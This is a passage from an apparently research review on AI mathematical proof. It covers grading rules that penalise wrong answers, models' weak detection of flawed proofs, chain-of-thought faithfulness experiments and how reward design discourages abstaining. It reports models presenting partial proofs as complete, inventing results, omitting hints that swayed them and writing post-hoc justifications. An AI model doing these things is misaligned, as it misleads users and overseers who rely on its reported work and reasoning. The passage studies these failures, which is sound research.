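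Momus's solutions to problems 2 and 5 also included statements that they were partial. These statements are weaker evidence that the model recognised its limits, because the team reported that technical faults had caused the surrounding software to insert disclaimers in some outputs. The solution to problem 9 opened with a statement that it was partial, but much of the rest was written as though it were complete.

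ProofCouncil's honest partial solution and ChatGPT's invented theorem were both rejected. That is reasonable if the only question is whether the problem has been solved, but it does not reward a system for choosing the honest answer over the invented one. Much of the software built around models also discourages stopping. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that a basic language model given an unsolved problem will either say the problem is too hard or invent a solution or citation. Developers respond by using further models to check its work and push it to continue. This solves more problems, but it could also turn some honest refusals into bad proofs.

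For the October round, First Proof (2026) introduced negative marks to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. Scores ran from −1 to 1. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that blank submissions and openly partial results scored zero for correctness. If a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, a system with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 from submitting, so it should submit only when p is above one half.

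First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that Siege, an Anthropic system that uses Claude Opus 5.5, left some problems blank. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege declined five of the ten problems and that three of its other five proofs were marked correct. GPT-6 Astra got seven right. Every problem that Siege declined was solved by at least one other system, so Siege may have solved fewer problems because it was cautious. The penalty did not have the same effect on Humanize, a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, since all its submissions contained major errors.

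### Recognising a flawed proof

A model could avoid hiding gaps if it found them before giving its answer. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models write proofs without gaps and how well they find gaps in proofs. The first part asks for proofs of 200 undergraduate problems and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 64.5% on the undergraduate problems and 48.9% on the doctoral ones. An automatic grader accepted a proof only if it passed all eight separate checks, and the researchers had removed the problems that models solved easily, so these scores do not show how often GPT-5.5 would fail on ordinary coursework.

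In the second part, models judged 888 proofs that other model runs had written. Experts had already marked the errors in these proofs, separating fatal errors, which break the argument, from errors that a small correction could repair. The table gives percentages for four models. Its last column counts a rejection only if the model's explanation agreed with the experts'.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected with a sound explanation |
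|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 came second at writing undergraduate proofs, but when judging proofs it accepted more than 60% of the invalid ones. The proofs it judged were harder to assess than average because Kong and colleagues chose those on which an automatic checker had been inconsistent. Still, most errors were invalid proofs accepted as valid. *QEDBench* (2026) also found that several AI judges gave university-level proofs higher marks than human graders did.

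### Checking the answer instead of the argument

One explanation is that models check whether the answer is right and pay too little attention to the reasoning. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested this with a dataset called VAIR, short for "valid answer, invalid reasoning". They took school and competition problems with good solutions and left the final answer correct, but damaged the reasoning in one of four ways: removing a necessary fact from the question, deleting an essential step, shuffling the steps, or replacing the argument with a circular one.

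Six frontier models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, after reading instructions and six examples. Any grade below 3 counted as spotting a damaged solution. Each model could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, but GPT-5.4 spotted only 47.9% of the damaged solutions and GPT-5 only 52.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 78.6%. The models spotted an average of 95.8% when the answer was wrong as well as the reasoning.

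The researchers gave similar tasks to 195 adults in the United States, who solved 80.8% of the problems and graded 74.5% of the damaged solutions correctly, a difference of only about 6 points. The comparison is not quite fair to the models, because the adults saw only school-level problems. The models also had competition problems, on which they graded worse.

The models caught most circular arguments but did badly on shuffled and deleted steps. In one shuffled solution, a viewer watches a 52-hour show over five days, and every calculation needed to find Friday's 19 hours is there, but out of order. GPT-5.4 solved the problem itself, confirmed each number and gave full marks, remarking that the order was "not ideal". The instructions said to penalise this, so the grade was wrong, though many teachers would sympathise. Because a shuffled solution can contain every claim the conclusion needs,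 deleted steps are much closer to the hidden gaps in research proofs. People did little better than chance on deleted steps, so the small overall difference for people doesn't show that they are good at noticing a missing step.

The evidence for the proposed cause is stronger. Sun and colleagues found that models often solved the problem independently, found that the answers matched, and then missed the flaw or produced a false justification for it. These justifications disappeared when the answer was wrong. In three small open models, the researchers also replaced the internal activity associated with the final answer with activity from an incorrect one, which made the models more likely to reject the flawed reasoning. This shows that the correct answer helped cause the mistaken verdicts, at least in those models. It is not the only cause, since some kinds of flaw were much easier to miss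 than others.

This habit would be especially harmful when a model reviews its own work. If it solves the problem again and gets the same answer, the agreement is no evidence that either argument is sound. Comparing answers is even less useful for a proof, because the question already states the conclusion. Claude's solution to the Putnam problem and o1's argument about the chameleons would both pass a check of the answer.

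Some evaluations of research mathematics still depend on this kind of review. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), GPT models proposed proofs or counterexamples for 125 of 200 conjectures sampled from recent preprints, and a new instance of the same model reviewed each proposal. The paper warns against treating the number of proposals that passed as the number of problems solved.

Reviewing with several models may work better. In First Proof's October round, ProofCouncil combined GPT-6 Astra with Claude and Gemini models and solved nine problems, two more than GPT-6 Astra solved alone. But it cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra, so the gain may have come from extra attempts as much as from better checking.

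Asking about one step at a time also seems to help. When Arcuschin and colleagues showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet its own Putnam solutions in new conversations and asked about individual steps, it identified 17 of the 21 confirmed shortcuts. It also flagged 88 of the other 1,240 steps, about five for every shortcut it caught. Some of those 88 may be real flaws that the original search missed, but a person would have to check each one.

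## Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Gemini may have reached its wrong answer about the chameleons by following the method and making a mistake with the remainders. Or it may have started from "no", the answer to the famous version, and then written an argument to support it. The mistake fits the second explanation rather well, since the corrected argument would not have ruled anything out. But models also make arithmetic mistakes when they have no answer to justify, and the finished solution would look the same either way.

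How to prevent a wrong answer depends partly on whether the written reasoning produced it. A check that catches a bad step should change the answer if the method misled the model, but if the answer came first, the check may only lead the model to write a different justification.

Arcuschin and colleagues define faithfulness as how closely the steps in a chain of thought match the reasoning the model actually used. Post-hoc rationalisation is therefore unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits faithfulness into four conditions. The steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on them, the steps must leave out no important cause, and they should be logically sound. The last condition is less closely tied to faithfulness than the others, because a model can reason badly and still report its reasoning accurately.

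### What each explanation predicts

Researchers can test a chain of thought by altering it or by examining internal activity before the model starts writing. The two explanations predict different results.

| Test | If the method led to the answer | If the answer came first |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the chain short and ask for an answer | The final answer appears only once the method has produced it | The final answer appears at once |
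| Insert an error into one step | The error carries through to the answer | The answer stays the same |
| Replace the chain with irrelevant text | The model loses the answer | The model keeps the answer |
| Predict the answer from internal activity before the reasoning | Little better than guessing | Largely successful |

An unchanged answer is ambiguous in the second test, because a model that notices and repairs the error will also keep its answer. A model that recognises a famous puzzle might recall the answer and the method together. The answer would then be available from the start, even though the model did not write the method to defend it. None of these tests would distinguish this case from one where it did.

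Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turn the removal of a chain into a score. Let p be the probability that the model gives its answer after its own chain, and q the probability that it gives the same answer when told not to think:

necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

A score near 1 is meant to indicate that the model needed the chain, and a score near 0 that it didn't. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the score is 0.91. But with p = 0.99 and q = 0.95, it is still 0.67, even though the model would almost always have given the same answer without thinking. The score can therefore exaggerate the chain's importance when the model is nearly certain of the answer with or without it.

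### Hints that go unmentioned

The first tests of this kind date from 2023. Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sample questions in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often chose that position again, and accuracy fell by up to 36%. The models justified the chosen option in their explanations but never mentioned its position. For *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut chains of thought short, added mistakes to them and paraphrased them. The answer depended on the chain much more in some tasks than in others.

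In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. Some hints were presented as a user's suggestion, others as metadata or a leak from the grading system. If a model switches to the hinted answer, the hint has evidently influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). The chains that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so a longer chain is not evidence of faithfulness.

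Young repeated the experiment with 12 openly downloadable reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, and the hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Models acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They acknowledged consistency hints (35.5%) and a user's suggestion (53.9%) least often, though Young had expected metadata and grading leaks to go unmentioned most often.

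A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a reader who sees only the answer would usually not learn of the hint. All these rates depend on what the researcher counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three classification methods to the same cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and for users' suggestions two of the methods agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

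Hint experiments show that a model can write a plausible argument for an answer without mentioning where the answer came from. They provide much less evidence about borrowed methods, because a hint supplies only an answer and the model has to find an argument for it, whereas a famous puzzle supplies both an answer and a method. Altered puzzles also contain no hint, and a model that adopts a hinted answer may not settle on an answer early without one. The contradictory answers about rivers and page counts that Arcuschin and colleagues collected are closer to ordinary use, because those questions contained no hint.

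### A method the model did not use

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced some of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They built an approximate copy of the model from parts that people can interpret and followed how each part influenced the answer. They then suppressed the corresponding activity in the real model to see whether the answer changed.

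When asked for 36 + 59, the model used two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used something like a memorised table to find the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how the model had got this answer, its written explanation described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens. The model had not used that method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

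Of their examples, this one comes closest to a borrowed method, because the model attributed its answer to the standard template for the problem. But the answer was correct, and the model gave that explanation only when asked afterwards.

In a harder case, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it cannot compute that cosine directly. Without a hint, its written reasoning described using a calculator, though it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation. When the user claimed to have got 4 by hand, the model worked backwards from that answer. It divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, presented 0.8 as the cosine, and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. Suppressing the model's internal activity for "4" or for "divide by 5" moved its output away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's written reasoning led to the new answer.

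By contrast, when the calculation required the square root of 0.64, the model did work out the square root of 64, and it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. Of the two calculations, the model was therefore faithful only on the one it could do. It is unclear whether this holds generally. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. They also could not rule out calculations that their method missed.

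### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for signs of an answer just before the reasoning began. They gave five small models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and recorded the internal activity at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". From 500 questions on each task, they computed a direction:

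direction = (average activity before "yes" answers) − (average activity before "no" answers)

To predict the answer to a new question, they measured how closely the model's activity lined up with this direction. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case ranks above a random "no" case, so 0.5 means guessing. The AUC was at least 0.98 in every model for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Reasoning also helped most on deduction. When Gemma 2 9B reasoned first, its accuracy rose from 65.4% to 89.6% on deduction, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms.

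A successful prediction does not prove that the early activity causes the answer. To test this, Cox and colleagues steered the model by adding multiples of the direction to its activity as it wrote. Steering often reversed correct answers, and did so more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction. In some of these cases the model invented a fact to support the new answer, for instance that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others it stated true facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

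The steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have reversed some answers directly, rather than by changing the reasoning. The results also may not apply to reasoning models, since steering rarely changed the answer in the one that Cox and colleagues tried.

Their other tests show that a model can have an answer early and still change it. Replacing the chain with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The models did not need the chain to answer questions about anachronisms, yet every model changed more than half of its answers on that task when the researchers edited the chain to argue for the wrong answer.

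Studies of reasoning models provide some similar evidence. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict whether such a model would call an outside tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. Steering reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the chain of thought often contained a justification for the reversal. But choosing whether to use a tool is simpler than solving a problem and may need less reasoning.

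### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At each point in the chain of reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways: using a classifier trained on the model's internal activity, stopping the model and making it answer, and asking another model to judge from the text alone.

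On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the first two methods predicted the answer well from the start, while the judge could predict it only once the text made it clear. In 215 of 522 chains from R1, the classifier was at least 90% confident throughout. One of these chains answered a question about what people meant by "New World Order". R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the classifier's confidence in one of them stayed above 90%.

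On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance. For R1 they then improved together, as expected if the written reasoning was producing the answer. For GPT-OSS-120B they improved less closely together, so the model may also have written some of its reasoning on hard questions after reaching the answer.

Classifiers like these can mislead because, just before a model names a possible answer, its internal activity must contain what it needs to write that name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this at points where a small model was about to mention a wrong candidate. They could predict that candidate 96.6% of the time, but the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. But in a reasoning model answering MMLU questions, the final answer was easier to predict than the next one mentioned.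 The problem therefore does not overturn Boppana and colleagues' result on MMLU. It also does not apply to their test in which they stopped the model and made it answer.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut each chain of reasoning after every sentence, made the model answer at that point, and recorded its confidence in the answer. In most chains, a single sentence took the model from uncertainty to its final answer. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. That sentence came after 43% to 68% of the chain in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the task, but after only 13% to 23% in Gemma 4.

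Before that sentence, models often became confident in other answers and then dropped them. After it, they kept writing checks and expressions of doubt that made almost no difference to the answer. One chain can therefore fit both explanations, because its early reasoning can produce the answer and the rest can have little effect on it. This would also explain how a model could write "wait" several times and still keep an unsuitable method.

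Scalena and colleagues confirmed the difference by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers in the part up to the decisive sentence and removed the rest, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they left that part alone and altered 20% of the numbers after it, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs. With half the numbers altered, it kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively. The later text was clearly less important, but altering half its numbers still changed the answer in 28% of runs, which is more than the "little to no" influence the paper describes.

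The study cannot show how often models settle on an answer before reasoning, because it excluded every case in which the model was already right without a chain or in which the chain raised its confidence by less than 0.5.

### Following an inserted error

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in a correct solution, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The table gives the percentage of these continuations that ended in a wrong answer.

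| Model | School word problems (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

For Gemma and Llama, the written steps mattered more on harder tasks. The first comparison was not quite fair, because the errors in the school problems were wrong numbers, while those in the other sets were mostly false statements. Jia and Mu therefore also put wrong numbers into difficult arithmetic problems, and Gemma gave a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases. False statements in the school problems led to a wrong answer in only 6.5%, so difficulty evidently mattered more than the type of error.

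The figure of 40.9% is probably too high. Two people checked a random sample and judged that 24% of the continuations on the hard reasoning tasks followed the error, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The order of the three sets stayed the same.

The DeepSeek model, which was trained on the outputs of a reasoning model, followed far fewer errors. This could mean that it ignored the written steps or caught the mistakes. Jia and Mu tried to distinguish these explanations, but their results depended heavily on how they worded the judge's instructions. Of the continuations in their main analysis that avoided the error, the judge classified 4.0% as silently ignoring it under one wording and 89.2% under another.

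Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models partial solutions to school math problems from GSM8K, with a false calculation such as 9 × 4 = 15. The smallest models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy, while larger ones lost much less. These partial solutions came from the dataset, whereas Jia and Mu used the model's own solutions to problems it could already solve. That may explain why Gemma was hardly affected in Jia and Mu's test.

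An inserted error is also easier to catch than an unsuitable method. A model can detect an error like "9 × 4 = 15" by checking the multiplication, but in o1's chameleon argument every calculation was correct and only the final inference failed. A model could therefore be good at repairing false steps and still follow a wrong method to the end.

### When models learn to skip steps

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained very small models from scratch on one type of sum, in order to control everything the models learned from. Each example had a question, one intermediate step and an answer, with all arithmetic done modulo 97:

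2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The answer is 96 because −1 leaves a remainder of 96 when divided by 97. A model could learn to compute this from the intermediate step, with one subtraction, or directly from the question, with a multiplication and a subtraction. The researchers replaced the 18 with a random number to find out which method the model had learned. Its answer should change if it uses the intermediate step and remain 96 otherwise.

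They then corrupted some of the training examples by putting a wrong number in the intermediate step while leaving the answer correct. When few examples were corrupted, the models used the step. Above a certain level of corruption, the models began to ignore the step and work from the question, though they still wrote the step down. That level depended on how often the question itself contained a wrong number, because a less reliable question made the step more useful by comparison.

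Without corruption, both strategies would have fitted the training data perfectly, but the models learned to use the step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for the simpler rule. They also found that making the question harder relative to the step reduced the skipping.

The experiment shows that unfaithful chains can arise from imitation alone, without any reward for hiding the real reasoning. Worked solutions on the web sometimes reach the right answer after a bad step, but nobody knows whether such solutions are common enough to have this effect on a large language model. The models in the experiment had only three layers and were trained on one kind of problem.

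### Whether the text has to mean anything

Some researchers doubt that a chain of thought is reasoning at all. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that calling the text "reasoning" or "thinking" wrongly suggests that it shows how the model thinks, and so misleads users and researchers. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati compares the text to the mumbling people do to jog their memory. He hypothesizes that the words make the model more likely to retrieve something useful from its training, whether or not they describe a valid argument.

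One research group found that replacing correct reasoning chains with incorrect or irrelevant ones in training did not harm a model's performance on a formal reasoning task. Models trained only on correct chains also sometimes wrote invalid ones before a correct answer. In 2024, researchers at New York University showed that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain.

However, there is good evidence that models often need a long chain to reach the answer. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues built their experiments on three tasks in which the small model Qwen3-4B scored below 20% without a chain and above 90% with one. This alone does not refute Kambhampati, since the model might benefit from the extra computation of writing any text. Changing 20% of the numbers before the decisive sentence changed 39% of gpt-oss-20b's answers, which is stronger evidence because it should not have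 happened if the content were irrelevant.

The two sets of results are compatible. The experiments with dots and irrelevant chains show that a model can learn to use text that is meaningless to a human reader, but not that models trained in the usual way do so on hard problems, where the numbers they write clearly affect the outcome. A chain can also affect the answer without being a complete account of how the model found it.

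Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI's model reasons "like a human would", and he pointed to the published version of the chain of thought behind its result on the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. That version was a rewritten summary. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep their reasoning models' raw chains of thought private, so outsiders cannot run most of these tests on the strongest models.

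### Unfaithful reasoning and wrong reasoning

A reasoning chain's faithfulness is separate from its correctness. Claude's account of carrying the 1 was unfaithful, but carrying is a valid method and 95 is the right answer. When Gemma followed an inserted error in a hard sum, its answer was wrong but did depend on the written steps. The steered model's claim that Messi plays basketball was false and a poor explanation of what had changed its answer.

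Some definitions of unfaithful reasoning don't separate reasoning that is wrong from reasoning that didn't produce the answer. Under one of the two definitions that Wang and colleagues use, a chain is unfaithful whenever a step or the answer is wrong. A chain that contains a mistake and follows it to a wrong answer would count as unfaithful, even though the written steps produced that answer. Their test of replacing a number avoids this problem.

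When a model confidently writes out a wrong method, finding the flaw in it helps a reader explain the answer only if the written reasoning is faithful, meaning that the model actually used that method. Barez and colleagues estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought treat the text as a real account of the model's computation, for example by reading it to diagnose errors. Researchers who do this could attribute an error to a method the model never used.

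### Tests on borrowed methods

Few of these experiments deal with borrowed methods. In many, the researchers supplied the cause themselves by planting a hint, inserting an error or steering the model. Boppana, Scalena and their colleagues studied chains that models wrote without such interference, but their questions didn't imitate famous problems that need a different method. Cox and colleagues leave failures caused by over-reliance on memory to future work.

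The most direct evidence comes from Jang and colleagues, who limited the length of Qwen3-32B's reasoning for another purpose and raised its accuracy on the altered AIME problems by about 22 points. If the model had already settled on its wrong answers when it reached the limit, stopping it would have made no difference. In at least a fifth of attempts, the later reasoning seems to have led the model away from a correct answer it could already give. However, the message that time was short may also have changed how the model approached the problem, and some of the longer attempts may have ended without an answer. Even so, the result favours the explanation that the method misled the model in at least some of its errors. The answers that were still wrong at the limit could fit either explanation.

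Applying Scalena and colleagues' procedure to unpuzzles could settle more of these cases. The usual argument for 10, Gemini's answer to the shortened locker puzzle, is that only the lockers with square numbers stay open. If Gemini were forced to answer after each sentence and gave 10 before writing anything about square numbers, the written argument could not have caused its error.

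## Why training favours answering over stopping

Whether a model chooses its method or its answer first, it could still write that the problem looks strange or that it has not found a proof. Something in training must make such a reply less likely than a long, unsuitable argument. Researchers have suggested causes at several stages, from the pretraining text to the rule that assigns rewards. These causes can operate together, but each would lead to different failures.

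### Common text and uncertain reading

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that models keep the marks of pretraining, which teaches them to predict likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well the input fits a candidate output, and the second measures how common that output is in general. If a task has only one correct output, the first factor should be zero for every other candidate. But a trained network only approximates this factor, so several candidates keep a nonzero probability, and the common ones have an advantage. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should behave as though they did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

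In one test, GPT-4 decoded messages in a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. It got 51% right when the messages were likely sentences and 13% when they were unlikely ones, although the procedure is the same. It also did worse on rare tasks. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. With a cipher that moves letters 12 places, it decoded a message that should have read "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as the fluent sentence "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", with no sign of difficulty.

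The same argument applies to whole solutions. Suppose, for illustration, that the famous chameleon puzzle is 1,000 times as common in training text as a version with an obvious answer. Suppose also that the wording with 15 purple chameleons is 50 times as likely to appear in a copy of the easy version as in a copy of the famous one, where it would be an error. Given that wording, the odds still favour the famous puzzle by 1,000 to 50, or 20 to 1. A person who often received miscopied puzzles might reason the same way, so the argument also covers the ReasoningTrap answers that treated an unusual condition as a typing error.

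Fascendini and colleagues found that models did worse on altered versions of the riddles they had memorised best, which supports this account. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide more mixed evidence in *ReverseMath*. They hid a number in each problem, supplied the original answer as a known fact, and asked for the hidden number. Models sometimes gave the original answer, which suggests memorisation, but they could also have copied it from the reversed question.

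On the 2024 AIME, all nine DeepSeek-R1, Nemotron and Qwen3 models were less accurate on the reversed problems than on the originals, while eight of the other eleven models were more accurate. The nine models had solved more of the originals, so their accuracy had more room to fall. But models from the same family tended to fail on the same reversed problems, which would be surprising if difficulty were the only cause.

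Task frequency alone doesn't easily explain why extended thinking made several models worse on ReasoningTrap. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the earlier tests on a preview version of o1. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely, but the frequency of the task mattered much less than it had for older models. o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as reliably as from the first (99.9% against 100%), and a clear gap returned only on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all begin with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. Reasoning training evidently weakened the advantage of common tasks. If familiarity were the only problem, this training should have helped with altered puzzles too.

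A more direct test would alter obscure problems as well as famous ones. If models reused the original method equally often on both, frequency in the training data would be a poor explanation.

### Many narrow rules

Another possibility is that models have no general procedure for deciding what a problem requires. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open-weight models complete arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced parts of a model's internal activity with activity from a different problem and recorded which replacements changed the answer. In the main model, Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons in each middle and later layer, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to preserve most of its performance.

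Most of these neurons behaved like narrow rules. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, while others responded to features such as an even first number. Each slightly raised the score of the numbers that fitted its rule, and 158 scored highest because it fitted many rules. When the researchers disabled the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the sums it applied to fell by 29 points on average, from 95%, while accuracy on other sums fell less.

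Nikankin and colleagues found that more rules applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, though they had expected the opposite. Together, the rules gave the correct number slightly less support in the sums it got wrong. If harder problems work similarly, many rules may apply even when a model is about to fail, so it could not rely on a shortage of rules as a signal to stop.

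Such rules could easily select the wrong method. A rule that responds to coloured chameleons, or to whether they can all become the same colour, still applies when 13 is changed to 15. Adding up scores also always produces a highest score, even if none of the rules is reliable, so a model would need further rules to recognise when to stop. This explanation extrapolates from two-number sums that the models answered without a chain of thought. The researchers also defined the categories of rules themselves, which could make the neurons seem more orderly than they are. A model that consistently responded to one decisive condition among many familiar features would be evidence against the explanation, and o3's results on the unpuzzles show that stronger models can often do this.

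In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) changed only the names or number formats in 677 school word problems, for instance replacing "$5" with "5 dollars". Qwen2.5-7B solved the original but failed the reworded version in 28.8% of pairs, Llama-3-8B in 33.5% and Mistral-7B in 45.1%. They then copied internal activity from the successful run into the failed one, one layer at a time. This repaired 43 of 60 failures in Llama, three in Mistral and none in Qwen, so similar-looking failures can have different internal causes.

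Rules tied to surface features would explain this fragility, but so could other mechanisms, and the experiment did not test whether the models used such rules. The experiment also used older models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the newer models in Golsefid's tests lost little accuracy from rewording.

### A reward with nothing for refusal

Outcome supervision doesn't reward a model for admitting that it is stuck. In the DeepSeek example with 16 attempts and 4 correct answers, an attempt that ended with "I don't know" would get the same advantage as a wrong answer, about −0.6. If none of the 16 attempts were correct, they would all get the same score and an advantage of zero. Training therefore never makes refusals more likely, and it makes them less likely whenever another attempt succeeds.

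Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect on four small open models. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition problems, all of which had answers. A correct answer earned 1, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, telling them to reply "I don't know" if they did not know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. After training, all four models refused less often, and none refused more than 16% of the questions in any of the three test sets.

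One of the unanswerable problems shows what replaced the refusals. In the original, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver must find the erased number given that the rest average 35 7/17. The unanswerable version doesn't say that the list starts from 1, so it has no unique answer. Erasing 37 from the numbers 27 to 44 gives the right average, but so does erasing 21 from the numbers 18 to 52. A model trained in the standard way assumed, with no support from the question, that there were 18 numbers, then did the algebra correctly and answered 37.

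The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Shi and colleagues counted a response as a refusal only if its answer box contained "I don't know", so a model that explained the flaw but didn't write that phrase in the box would count as having answered. The models also answered most unanswerable questions before this training, so reinforcement learning reduced an ability that was already weak. AbstentionBench's results for Tülu 3 suggest that earlier stages of training can weaken it too.

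The experiment also does not separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the choice of problems. The models never saw an unanswerable problem during this training, so they may have learned that every question has an answer. Rewarding refusal would not have changed this unless some of the problems called for refusal.

### When a guess pays

Kalai and colleagues make the incentive precise. Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model with probability p of being right can expect a score of

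p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

from answering. The denominator is positive, so the expected score is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. Answering then pays better than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

Ordinary grading doesn't penalise wrong answers, so t is 0 and the expected score is p. A model with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average by guessing than by admitting ignorance. The table shows the expected score under different grading rules for a model with a 20% chance of being right.

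| Threshold t | Loss for a wrong answer | Expected score from guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | Abstain |

Over 100 such questions, a model that always guessed would average 20 points with no penalty and −220 with a threshold of 0.75. A model that always abstained would score zero in both cases. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) First Proof's October rule deducted a point for a wrong proof, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5.

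The argument matters in practice because most prominent tests do not penalise wrong answers. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark answers from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing false statements. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these graders may occasionally accept a wrong answer that sounds right.

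The benchmark argument explains models' behaviour only if developers select or train models to do well on such tests. Reinforcement learning is a more direct link, because rewards like DeepSeek's apply the same rule during training. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a 2025 paper that proposes also rewarding calibration, notes that rewarding correctness alone can encourage guessing.

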